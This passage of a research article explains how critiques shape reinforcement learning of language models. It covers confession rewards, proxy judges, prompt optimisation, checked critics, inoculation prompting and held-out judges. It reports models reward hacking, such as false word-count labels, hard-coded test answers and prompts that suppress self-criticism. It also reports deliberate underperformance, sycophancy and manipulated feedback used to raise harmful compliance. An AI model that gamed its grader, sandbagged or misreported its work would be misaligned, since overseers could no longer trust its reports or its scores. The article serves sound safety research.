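The alternative is to reward self-assessment for accuracy without letting it affect the answer's score. DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier scores the proof without reading the self-analysis, so a model can't raise that score by praising its own proof. Similarly, in OpenAI's confessions, the model answers and then writes a report on whether it met each requirement. A separate reward depends only on the report's honesty, so admitting a fault does not reduce the reward for the answer.

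*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a policy that cheats on a task might still confess. If an honest attempt at a hard program has a 10% chance of passing and a trick has a 50% chance, the trick has the higher expected reward. In the confession, denying the trick might also work half the time, but the model can show exactly how it cheated, and the judge has only that one claim to check. If the judge accepts honest admissions more than half the time, admitting the trick has a higher expected reward than denying it.

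One test of this used a deliberately weak judge and requests that specified the number of words in each sentence. When asked for a letter from a chef in alternating sentences of 12 and 18 words, the model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever its real length. As training went on, the judge caught fewer of the failures in the answers. But the model's confessions, with the same judge, became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all of its failures. In its confession about the chef's letter, it reported that it had added the labels and still missed the word counts.

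A confession does not fix the letter, and it depends on the model knowing what it did. Barak and colleagues found that models were less likely to confess when they failed because they were confused than when they cheated on purpose. Training also made the result of one test worse. In that test, a model that deliberately answered badly to avoid a rule against deploying models that scored too well often admitted its wrong answers but didn't explain why it gave them.

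Training a model to be honest in one kind of report may make it more honest in others. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models to admit factual mistakes and found that this made them more likely to reveal hidden objectives. Those objectives came from the prompt, however, and objectives learned in training may behave differently. Training a model to confess could also affect its ordinary answers, since both use the same weights. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by confining the honesty training to a small add-on that is switched off while the model answers.

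Rewarding a policy for admitting faults in its stories works only when a judge can check those faults. The reward encourages truthful critiques when the policy admits that the story's dead father makes a phone call, but rewarding it for admitting a lack of sensory detail would again teach it the judge's taste.

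## Can critiques be used without the policy reading them?

A developer can use a critique in training without showing it to the policy. They can convert the critique into rewards for particular phrases, use it to train the reward model to judge better, or have another language model use it to rewrite the policy's instructions. In each case the critique stays out of the policy's context, but the critic's preferences can still affect the policy through the rewards or new instructions.

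### Rewarding parts of an answer

Ordinary GRPO penalises every sentence of the piano story because of the dead father's phone call. *Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses critiques to aim the penalty more narrowly. GPT-4o first reasons about each sample answer, writes a critique, and then lists good and poor phrases from the answer, each of which the critique has to support. For a summary of a Reddit post about an unpublished novel, it listed "200 page unpublished novel" as good and "first time author" as poor. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model then learns to write the same kind of critique and lists, and becomes the reward model.

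During training, a program finds the listed phrases in the policy's answer and gives each token $t$ a reward:

$$\delta_t = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the token is in a good phrase,} \\ -1 & \text{if it is in a poor phrase,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The policy update uses PPO, an older relative of GRPO that estimates a separate advantage for each token. Leaving out the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a learned estimate of future reward that PPO subtracts, the advantage is

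$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} (\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\,\delta_k,$$

where $T$ is the last token and $\gamma\lambda$ is typically about 0.95. A token therefore gets most credit for its own reward and for rewards that come soon after it. In the piano story, the words of the phone call would each get −1, while a good opening paragraph would keep its positive rewards.

The table compares this method with PPO trained on a single score per answer. The last column shows the results when GPT-4o labelled the phrases without first working out a critique.

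| Test | Score only | Text2Grad | Text2Grad, labels without critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (overlap with human summaries, ROUGE-L) | 0.262 | 0.291 | 0.275 |
| Programs (average % correct on four tests) | 62.5 | 66.1 | 59.2 |
| General requests (AlpacaEval, judged by a language model) | 32.4 | 34.7 | 28.6 |

The programming result is the most convincing because running a program tests it without relying on a judge's taste. One faulty program had to decide whether two strings of brackets could balance when joined, but it never tried joining them in either order. Score-only training gave it −2 without showing where the problem was. Text2Grad penalised the faulty loop, and the policy learned to write the missing checks.

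Precise rewards help only if they are assigned to the right words. Without the critiques, the phrase labels did worse than a single score on programs and general requests. Labelling about 70% of the tokens in each summary, instead of about 30%, lowered the overlap score to 0.196. The trained reward model also only roughly reproduces GPT-4o's labels. On general requests, fewer than half of the tokens it marked as poor had also been marked by GPT-4o, and it found only 22% of the tokens GPT-4o had marked. On programs, the two figures were much higher, at 84% and 71%.

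Complaints about something missing are lost or misplaced in this conversion. GPT-4o criticised the summary above for leaving out the writer's fear of rejection, but the summary has no phrase to which that criticism can be attached. The piano critic's request for sensory detail has the same problem. A program can only penalise text that is present, so it either drops the request or deducts a point per token from a plain but harmless sentence.

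The judge's taste still affects the rewards when the policy writes a story that does mention the smell of the wood. If the reward model lists the description as a good phrase, every token in it gets +1, so thirty tokens of description get three times as much reward as ten. The reward model learned its preferences from GPT-4o, and it now passes them to the policy as rewards that are more precisely targeted than a single score. But the policy never reads that a particular judge likes description, so it will probably acquire a habit of describing things rather than a belief about its grader.

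### Teaching the reward model

Critiques can also improve the judge before it scores anything. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, consider an expert who can judge the policy's work well but has time to review only a small part of it. A cheaper model, the proxy, receives the expert's critiques and scores the policy's work during training.

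The experiments tested this on two tasks, with a strong language model in place of the human expert. In both tasks, the policy and the proxy started from the same model.

| | Short stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Write a story of about 1,000 words on a suggested topic | Plan the first experiment for a proposed AI alignment project |
| Policy and proxy | Qwen3-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
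| Expert | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |

To find out how much improvement was possible, they also trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 gradings. That raised the expert's score by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for plans. They report every other method as a share of this gain:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{S - S_0}{S_{\max} - S_0},$$

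where $S$ is the expert's score for the trained policy, $S_0$ its score before training, and $S_{\max}$ its score after direct training. Recovering 35% of the gain for stories, for example, means a rise of about 14 points.

Without help from the expert, a proxy using the expert's grading instructions recovered 8% for stories and 39% for plans at the best point in training. The policy began to over-optimise within a few hundred steps.

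Ye and Benton first tried to improve the proxy by changing its prompt. For stories, the expert graded some of the policy's work. A strong model then compared ten of those gradings with the proxy's and wrote a rubric to correct the differences. They generated twenty such rubrics and combined the three that agreed best with the expert. The policy then trained for 50 steps, after which the expert graded 100 new stories. Training continued unless the policy's average score had fallen significantly, in which case they stopped, collected new critiques and wrote new rubrics before resuming.

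Most of the expert's work went into these checks and into choosing between prompts. The rubrics raised the share recovered for stories to about 35%, but nearly all of the improvement came before the second set. For plans, the rubrics did no better than the unaided proxy, perhaps because Haiku was already a decent judge. Putting full examples of the expert's grading in a shared prompt worked less well than writing rubrics.

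Fine-tuning the proxy to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores worked much better. Ye and Benton updated the proxy every few hundred steps, without waiting for over-optimisation. The numbers in brackets show how many times fewer expert gradings each method needed than direct training.

| How the proxy learned from the expert | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| No help from the expert | 8% | 39% |
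| Rubrics in its prompt | 35% (50 times fewer) | 35% (30 times fewer) |
| Fine-tuning on fewer gradings | 80% (up to 20 times fewer) | 100% (10 times fewer) |
| Fine-tuning on more gradings | 100% (3 times fewer) | 100% |

The savings are limited because fine-tuning on a small set of story gradings at first made the proxy agree less with the expert. Even the story run that used the fewest gradings started with 3,000 and added 1,500 at each update.

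The critiques seem to have mattered more than the scores. In one version, the proxy read only the expert's critique of a story, wrote its own grading, and then learned to produce that grading without the critique (self-distillation applied to the judge). The proxy recovered about 80%, as much as when it also had the expert's scores. When Ye and Benton trained a proxy on the scores alone, with as much data as in the most successful story run, the policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps of every update.

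That comparison changes two things at once, though. The scores-only proxy output a number directly, while the others wrote out their reasoning before scoring. Liu and colleagues found that judges that don't reason are easier to game even when no critique is involved in training the policy. Some of the benefit Ye and Benton attribute to critiques could therefore come from the proxy reasoning before it scores.

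The timing of the critiques matters too. Ye and Benton restarted the story policy from scratch with proxies saved at different stages. The proxy that had received critiques of only the original policy's stories did not recover the full gain, but proxies from later updates did. Stories stuffed with descriptions of smells and textures, for example, may appear only once training has begun to favour them, and a proxy that has never encountered such a story may not predict that the expert would dislike it.

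None of this corrects the expert. If $e$ is the expert's score, the proxy gap splits into two parts:

$$r^{\star} - \tilde{r} = (r^{\star} - e) + (e - \tilde{r}).$$

Giving the expert's critiques to the proxy reduces the proxy's error in imitating the expert, but not the expert's own errors. A closer imitation also passes on more of the expert's taste, which is quite specific in this experiment because the grading instructions told Opus 4.1 to mark down clichés, overwrought writing and explicit philosophical musings.

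The same expert also measured success, and no held-out judge or person graded the stories. Recovering 100% therefore means scoring as high with Opus 4.1 as a policy trained directly on its scores. Even that direct training eventually made the outputs lose their variety, and Ye and Benton had to choose by hand where to stop it. The exact percentages are also uncertain because each method had only one or two runs. The experiment does show that an expert's critiques can make a cheap judge much harder to exploit, by the expert's own standards, while the policy receives only scores.

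### Critiques written by people

Using human critics would at least change whose errors the reward model inherits. People who compare two answers for a preference dataset often write a sentence or two explaining their choice, but training usually ignores these explanations. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses them to train judges. The judge writes an evaluation without seeing the annotator's explanation. Training then moves the judge's next-word probabilities towards those it would have had with the explanation in its context.

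Reading the reason sometimes settled the judge's choice of criterion and sometimes reopened a choice it had made too quickly. In one story comparison, the judge without the reason gave "originality" a probability of 83% as its next criterion. The annotator had cared about verifiable facts, and with that reason in its context the judge spread its probability over alternatives such as correctness and fidelity. Hong and colleagues got their best results by training only on the 30% of positions where the reason narrowed the judge's options least or widened them most. Judges trained this way also used a wider range of criteria than judges trained on every position.

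The baseline judges were rewarded only for picking the answer that annotators preferred. With the new method, the larger model (30 billion parameters) improved from 74.1% to 80.5% accuracy on chat comparisons and from 71.8% to 79.2% on factual accuracy. The method brought no clear benefit on mathematics, as one would expect where everyone agrees on the criterion.

Hong and colleagues also had each judge pick the best of eight creative-writing answers in a knockout tournament. Claude Sonnet 5 then compared the winners with reference answers and preferred the winners 63.2% of the time when the judge had learned from reasons, and 55.6% when the judge had learned from verdicts alone. This is encouraging for creative writing, but picking one of eight answers is a mild test, and accuracy on fixed answers did not predict how well Liu and colleagues' judges withstood training.

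### Rewriting the policy's instructions

A critique can also improve the policy's work with no change to its weights, if a second language model, the optimiser, uses it to edit the policy's prompt. In *GEPA* (2025), Agrawal, Tan and colleagues describe such a method, which works like a small evolutionary search:

1. Start a pool with one simple prompt.
2. Pick a prompt from the pool and have the policy use it on a small batch of tasks.
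3. Show the optimiser the prompt, the policy's work, the scores, and any text that the evaluation produced, such as an error message or a judge's comments.
4. Have the optimiser diagnose what went wrong and write a new prompt.
5. Add the new prompt to the pool if it scores better on the same batch, and test it on a separate set of tasks.
6. Repeat until the budget runs out, then keep the prompt with the best average.

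GEPA builds on prompts that are the best on at least one task, more often choosing those that are best on several. This keeps useful but unusual ideas that could be lost if it always built on the prompt with the highest average. On four tasks, including answering questions from several documents and following precise instructions, GEPA beat GRPO by 10% on average with up to 35 times fewer attempts by the policy.

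It did much worse on Ye and Benton's tasks. With a few hundred to a few thousand of the expert's critiques, it recovered none of the possible gain for stories and 25% for research plans. Instructions can tell a model which document to look for next, but they may do little for a model that can't yet write a good story. (Feedback Descent, the prompt optimiser in Song and colleagues' writing experiment, did raise story scores.)

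The judge's preferences can also reach the policy in words through the new prompt. A comment about the smell of the wood could become "use all five senses", or it could become "the grader gives higher scores for sensory detail". The second gives the policy the information that hiding the critique was meant to withhold. But a person can read the prompt, which is hard to do with billions of weights, and can remove a sentence's effect by deleting it.

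### Can a person spot the hack in a prompt?

In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) ran GEPA on three tasks with deliberately faulty rewards and compared the resulting prompts with the written reasoning of policies trained by reinforcement learning. The policy was Qwen3-30B-A3B in both cases, and the optimisers were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

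- In a multiple-choice test, half of the questions contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a fake piece of grading code, and the reward went to answers that followed the hint.
- In a conversation task, users asked about delusional ideas. The reward favoured agreeing with users whose history showed blind trust in AI, and sensible answers for everyone else.
- In a word-chain task, the policy linked two words through common phrases and then had to list reasons why each link might be invalid. The grader read those reasons, so honest self-criticism could lower the score.

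Of these, the word chain is the closest to a policy persuading its judge. One of the resulting prompts had the policy declare every link valid and included the line "Never say 'Invalid' or express doubt about your own answer." With that prompt, the policy withheld honest self-criticism in 92% of its answers.

Anyone reading that prompt could see the problem, but it was much harder to see in the reasoning of policies trained by reinforcement learning. Among word-chain policies that hacked often, the written reasoning revealed the intention in about 1% of hacked answers, while the GEPA prompts revealed it in 93%. But the 93% comes from runs where Biddulph and Carroll asked the optimiser to look for hacks. Without that request, only one run learned to hack the word chain often, and its prompts revealed the hack 32% of the time. On the multiple-choice test, the request made almost no difference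 to how clearly the prompts described the hack.

The gap is less certain for the conversation task. GPT-5 found signs of hacking in 45% of the reasoning from the policies that hacked most, but Biddulph and Carroll estimate that Claude Opus 5 would have found them in about 75%. They still expect the prompts to reveal hacking more often. They also chose hacks that a model can carry out without thinking them through. More elaborate cheating, such as exploiting software tests, often shows up in a model's reasoning, so prompts may have less of an advantage there.

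In these experiments, GEPA normally received only scores, not critiques. So a prompt optimiser can find and describe a judge's weakness without any comments from the judge.

### Deleting the bad instructions

Once the hack is written in plain words, a developer can delete it and keep the rest of the prompt. Biddulph and Carroll had a language model do this in place of a person. On all three tasks, hacking fell and a separate measure of true quality rose. The word-chain results show that this method depends heavily on knowing what to look for.

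| Word-chain prompt | True quality (0 to 1) | Answers that hacked |
|---|---|---|
| As GEPA wrote it | 0.39 | 47% |
| After deleting the specific hack | 0.49 | 25% |
| After deleting anything that looked like a hack | 0.41 | 43% |

The drop in hacking accounts for the whole rise in quality to 0.49. Honest self-criticism makes up half of the quality measure, so cutting hacking by 22 points would raise quality by about 0.11 even if the chains stayed the same. The result does suggest that the deletions did not harm the chains themselves, which matters because the aim was to keep those useful instructions.

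The general search for hacks failed because instructions such as "Do NOT include critique" look harmless to an editor who doesn't know that the user asked for a critique. Hacks would be even harder to spot in instructions for writing stories. "Use all five senses" is ordinary writing advice, and an editor can't tell from the sentence alone whether it makes stories better or merely pleases one judge. To find out, a developer would need people or a held-out judge to compare stories written with and without it.

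Deletion can also leave traces. In the conversation task, one prompt still recommended jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance", and the policy continued to support delusions with pseudoscience. An earlier version of the word-chain task produced prompts that banned weak links but also required chains of exactly three words. The policy typically met the length requirement by using a weak link, which it did not disclose. Neither instruction describes a hack, but a careful reader might notice that they conflict.

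Readability can also reduce performance. On two of the three tasks, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did, although reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many attempts. Showing the optimiser answers from a policy trained by reinforcement learning narrowed the gap, most clearly on the word chain, where it added about 0.18 to a reward that runs from 0 to 1. If the prompts earn less because they miss some hacks, that isn't a problem, but some of the missing reward may reflect real skill that doesn't fit into a page of instructions.

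### When the prompt itself games the criteria

Biddulph and Carroll's prompts were mostly short enough to check. Other optimisers write prompts that are much harder to supervise. Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) found this in *PrefPO* when they compared their own method with the established TextGrad. TextGrad has a language model criticise the policy's output and repeatedly revises the prompt in response. In PrefPO, a judge compares the outputs of two prompts without seeing the prompts, and an optimiser uses the judge's comments to rewrite the losing prompt.

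The researchers tested TextGrad and PrefPO on 148 requests with checkable requirements, such as a minimum number of sentences, that GPT-4o sometimes failed to meet. TextGrad's rewritten prompts got GPT-4o to meet the requirements in all twenty attempts for 84.5% of the requests, about the same as PrefPO's 82.4%. GPT-4.1 then checked whether the rewritten prompts gamed the criteria, and flagged 85.8% of TextGrad's and 37.2% of PrefPO's. When the researchers asked PrefPO's optimiser to change as little as possible, the flagged share fell to about 31%, but the success rate also fell, to 75.7%.

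GPT-4.1 also flagged 12.8% of the original requests, which no optimiser had changed, and no person checked its verdicts. The developers of PrefPO ran the comparison and didn't include GEPA. Some of the flagged changes are also milder than the word "hacking" suggests. In one, TextGrad changed "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65". An answer with 65 sentences still meets the user's request, with a margin for miscounting, although the new instruction rules out a better answer with 52.

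Still, the finding shows that a readable prompt isn't necessarily safe. TextGrad's prompts were on average nearly 15 times as long as the originals, compared with about 5 times for PrefPO's. One TextGrad prompt was 4,002 characters long, while PrefPO's prompt for the same request was 350. A developer could easily miss a harmful line in a prompt that long, especially with hundreds to check. Shortening the prompts may help. Biddulph and Carroll cut theirs to less than half their length while keeping at least 95% of the reward, and the shortened prompts still described the hacks.

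Prompt optimisation may be most useful as a test of the judge before reinforcement learning begins. A developer could run GEPA against the story judge, read the winning prompts, and correct the judge if they contain mostly instructions to add smells and textures. The policy would then train on the corrected scores, without seeing the prompts or the critiques. However, the test can miss a bias that favours something the policy already does. When Biddulph and Carroll's policy already avoided criticising itself, the optimised prompts did not need to mention it. Similarly, if the policy already fills its stories with sensory detail, the winning prompt may not mention it, even if the judge greatly overrates it.

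## What reduces the risk when the policy does read them?

A developer who shows critiques to the policy can still limit what the policy learns about its judge by choosing who writes the critiques and restricting what they may contain. The developer can also watch for signs that the policy is gaming the judge.

### Letting one model criticise and another score

The risk is lower when one model writes the critique and another scores the revision. In the piano example, the same judge did both, so adding sensory detail was sure to raise the score. With a separate scorer, the policy still learns from the critique that the dead father can't telephone. It may also learn that the critic favors details like the smell of the wood, but training won't reinforce them unless the scorer favors them too. Even feedback modelling would only teach the policy to predict the critic, which doesn't set its reward.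 The scorer should also read each revision without the earlier drafts, because seeing them may inflate its scores.

This protection is only as good as the difference between the two models' tastes. Studies of judging panels suggest that the difference is often small. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth with the formula

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho},$$

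where $k$ is the number of judges and $\rho$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. For its nine judges $\rho$ was 0.39, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would have been expected to produce less than one such item.

Judges from the same family can share even more errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the errors of two Qwen judges that differed only in training seed had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. But family didn't explain most of the shared errors, and the study's main panel of ten judges gave only about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges would.

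As a rough illustration, suppose that tastes in fiction correlate across models as these errors do, and that the critic and scorer have equally strong tastes. When one model was both critic and scorer, adding sensory detail raised the piano story's score by 2 points without improving the story. With a different model as scorer, such advice would raise the score by an average of about 0.5 points at a correlation of 0.24, or 0.7 at 0.37. Removing the phone call would still add 3 points. The share of the policy's score gain that comes from taste would therefore fall from 40% to 14% at the lower correlation, or 20% at the higher one.

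Some errors may come from the task of judging itself. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 cases in which a training judge gave credit that three stronger judges all refused. The weaker of the two training judges made about seven times as many of these errors as the other, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. Both training judges came from OpenAI, so the similarity could instead come from their shared origin. Before training, a developer could have the proposed critic and scorer grade a few hundred stories that people have also graded, and check whether the two models overrate the same ones.

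### Keeping critiques to faults that can be checked

Another safeguard is to show the policy only criticism that has passed a test. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a test to set the reward. A critic names one fault that an answer probably has, such as a false claim in a biography, and a validator separate from both models checks it. If the fault is real, the critic receives a reward of 1 and the policy receives 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed.

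The method avoids checking everything because an answer meets all its requirements exactly when it meets the one it is most likely to fail:

$$R(x,y,c) = 1 \text{ for every } c \iff \min_c R(x,y,c) = 1,$$

where $R$ is 1 if answer $y$ to prompt $x$ meets requirement $c$, and 0 otherwise. A good critic finds that weakest point. The table shows the results for eight-sentence biographies by an 8-billion-parameter model, which the validator checked against Wikipedia.

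| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct | Checks used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | – |
| Score from a reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | – |
| Check of every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

On programming, RLAC averaged 53.2% across several benchmarks, against 52.3% for a method that ran a full set of tests on every program, and it used about a fortieth as many test runs. But RLAC depends entirely on the validator. When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, a smaller model's biographies were slightly less accurate after training than before.

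RLAC's policy learns only from the verdicts and never reads the critic's words, so the experiment shows that checked criticism makes a good reward but doesn't test whether it is safer for a policy to read. A developer could use the same check to delete any claim that fails it before the policy sees the critique.

In the piano story, a validator can find the paragraph where the father dies and the scene where he telephones. The filter removes "The prose needs more sensory detail" because it makes no factual claim. But the critic could instead write that the story never mentions a smell, which may be true but is a fault only if someone has decided that stories need smells. Similarly, the father's phone call is a fault only if the user didn't ask for a ghost story. The developer therefore also needs a written list of what counts as a fault, such as contradictions and departures from the user's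 request.

The filter also removes a lot of good editorial advice that can't be checked in this way. For example, the policy would never receive a critic's correct comment that the ending is rushed.

### Training the critic against answers that fool it

A policy can learn to avoid only the faults that a fixed critic looks for. One response is to train the critic on answers written to get past it. OpenAI's work on prover-verifier games (2024) did this with school mathematics. A small verifier learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, while a larger model learned to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept and wrong ones that would fool it. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and people with little time found the correct solutions easier to check.

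Wu and colleagues compared a frozen critic with one that kept learning. On programming, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% as the policy adapted, while the learning critic's share stayed above 39%. The policy's final accuracy on one benchmark was slightly higher with the learning critic (93.3%) than with the frozen one (92.1%).

The biographies show more clearly what can go wrong. With the smaller model, the frozen critic led to a slightly higher share of correct facts than the trained critic (82.5% against 81.7%), but only because the policy stated fewer facts. Its biographies had 17.8 correct facts on average, compared with 21.6 under the trained critic. A story critic that looks only for contradictions might similarly teach a policy to write plots with too few details to contradict each other.

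Training a critic this way requires knowing which faults are real. For stories, a developer could have a model plant a contradiction in a sound draft and reward the critic for finding it. The reward should not depend on a judge's opinion of the critique, since the critics in Kenton and colleagues' debates learned to win with longer arguments. This method doesn't work for matters of taste, such as whether a scene needs a smell, because there is no objective fault to plant.

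### Guarding against corrupted critiques

Anyone who can alter a critique can influence what the policy learns from it. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, measured this risk in prompt optimisation. The attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled, started at 7% to 8%.

| Condition | Largest change in attack success rate |
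|---|---|
| Harmful requests, genuine feedback | −2 points |
| Manipulated feedback | up to +48 points |
| Fake feedback from an attacker with no access to the scores | +23 points |
| The same attack, with a simple defence | +7 points |

The defence clearly marks which text came from the user, so that the optimiser doesn't treat it as feedback. All the requests in these runs were harmful. When only a tenth were harmful, the fake feedback still raised the rate by 10 points.

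If a policy learned from corrupted critiques, the damage would be in its weights, where it is harder to find than in a prompt. A developer can reduce the risk by sending critiques through a channel that users and the policy can't write to, and by marking each story as quoted material when the critic reads it. The critic could then more easily recognise a fake judge's report at the end of the piano story as part of the story. These measures don't stop a policy from writing a first draft that draws a convenient critique. Decoupled approval and MONA address the incentive to do that.

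### Changing what the policy learns from a hack

With inoculation prompting, the developer accepts that the policy may exploit its judge in training, but tries to stop the habit from carrying over into use. The developer asks for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompt and removes the request afterwards. For stories, the request might be: "This judge overrates sensory detail. Write whatever will score highest." If the prompt already accounts for the behaviour, training should have less effect on how the model behaves without the prompt.

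Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues tested this with supervised fine-tuning in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a collaboration that included Anthropic researchers. In one experiment they trained a model entirely on programs that passed a visible test by hard-coding the answer. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model wrote correct programs more often after training than before. Prompts unrelated to cheating worked much worse. The method also reduced sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), but changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" removed much of the benefit.

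Later in 2025, Anthropic applied the method to reinforcement learning on its production coding tasks. Models that learn to cheat on such tasks can misbehave in unrelated ways too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) says Anthropic reported that inoculation cut this wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%. That figure doesn't measure how much the cheating itself fell.

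Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on coding problems with faulty tests until it cheated almost every time. With an inoculation prompt, the model behaved about as well elsewhere as models that had never learned to cheat. Using about 56,000 synthetic documents to teach it beforehand that reward hacking was acceptable made the wider misbehaviour worse. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) found no clear benefit from inoculation prompts on a 7-billion-parameter model, with one run per prompt. Their model also learned to cheat soonest when the prompt invited it to.

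For a story policy, it matters more whether the hack itself disappears along with the prompt. It did in *Countdown-Code* (2026), where two Qwen models cheated nearly every time in training and almost never afterwards. But Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, cite other work that found only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

The behaviour can also come back. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for false answers. Repeating that prompt later produced misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time when another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them. In another experiment, even a prompt with the opposite meaning could trigger the unwanted behaviour. These experiments used fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning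 may leave weaker triggers because the policy learns from its own answers. But a user who asks for a story that will impress a critic might still get the purple prose.

Africa and Holmes replaced the English prompt with a new token that they removed after training, so that users couldn't type it. In one test on reckless sports advice, typing the English prompt had produced misaligned answers 32% of the time, and the new method cut that rate to 0.1%. The method failed on sycophancy, the tested behavior closest to pleasing a judge.

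Inoculation has another drawback when used with critiques, because the prompt above tells the policy that it has a judge, describes the judge's taste and asks the policy to exploit it. If the policy learns to do this only when prompted, it will write normally without the prompt. Otherwise, the developer has taught it to do what its grader likes, which is the tendency that Marks and colleagues deliberately trained. Nobody appears to have tested inoculation with critiques of creative writing.

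### Checking the gain with other judges

Developers need to know when the policy has stopped improving. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policy's answers to a separate set of questions. The score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept climbing to 72%.

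The size of the gap between two judges' scores means little, because one judge may be more generous. But a constant difference in generosity can't make one score fall while the other rises, so Yang and colleagues look for the point where the two score curves diverge. They acknowledge that this doesn't rule out the possibility that the held-out judge's own errors change as the policy's writing changes.

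For stories, the check might work as follows, with invented scores from 1 to 10. At each checkpoint, the policy writes one story for each of the same 400 prompts without seeing critiques, as it would when deployed. Human readers grade 100 of the stories.

| Training step | Training judge | Held-out judges | Human readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 6.2 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| 200 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
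| 300 | 7.7 | 5.8 | 5.7 |
| 400 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 5.2 |

By step 200, scores have risen by 2.0 points from the training judge, 1.3 from the held-out judges and 1.1 from the readers. The gap between the training and held-out judges has grown from 0.4 to 1.1, but the stories are still getting better, so there is no reason to stop. By step 400, the training judge's gain has reached 3.3, while the held-out judges' gain has shrunk to 0.9 and the readers' to 0.4.

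Small drops can be noise. If the change in a story's score between two checkpoints has a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error of the average change is $1.5/\sqrt{400} = 0.075$ for the judges and $1.5/\sqrt{100} = 0.15$ for the readers. A reasonable rule is to stop when either average falls more than two standard errors below its best while the training judge's score is still rising, then return to the checkpoint with the best held-out score. At step 300 the drops are 0.1 and 0.2, within the limits of 0.15 and 0.3, so training continues. At step 400 they are 0.4 and 0.7, so the developer stops and restores the policy from step 200. Stopping also makes sense after three checkpoints in a row without a new best, because a policy can learn to get higher scores from its training judge without getting worse at writing.

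A developer can test the rule in advance. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a testbed that plants known biases in a judge to study how policies learn to exploit them. The developer could plant a preference for stories that end with a letter and see whether the held-out scores reveal it in time.

Held-out judges can miss errors they share with the training judge, including those caused by shared instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues found that even after training with their stronger judge, judges that used the rubric rated the trained policy's answers higher, while judges without it rated the original model's higher. The trained answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. At least one held-out judge should therefore compare stories without seeing the training criteria. Average scores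 also can't distinguish a policy that habitually describes smells from one that adjusts its writing to its judge. Telling them apart would take an audit that varies what the policy believes about the grader.

Held-out judges also become less reliable with repeated use. A developer who uses the same judges' scores to pick the best of many checkpoints and training runs is also selecting for those judges' errors. The final comparison needs new prompts and readers who had no part in choosing the winner.
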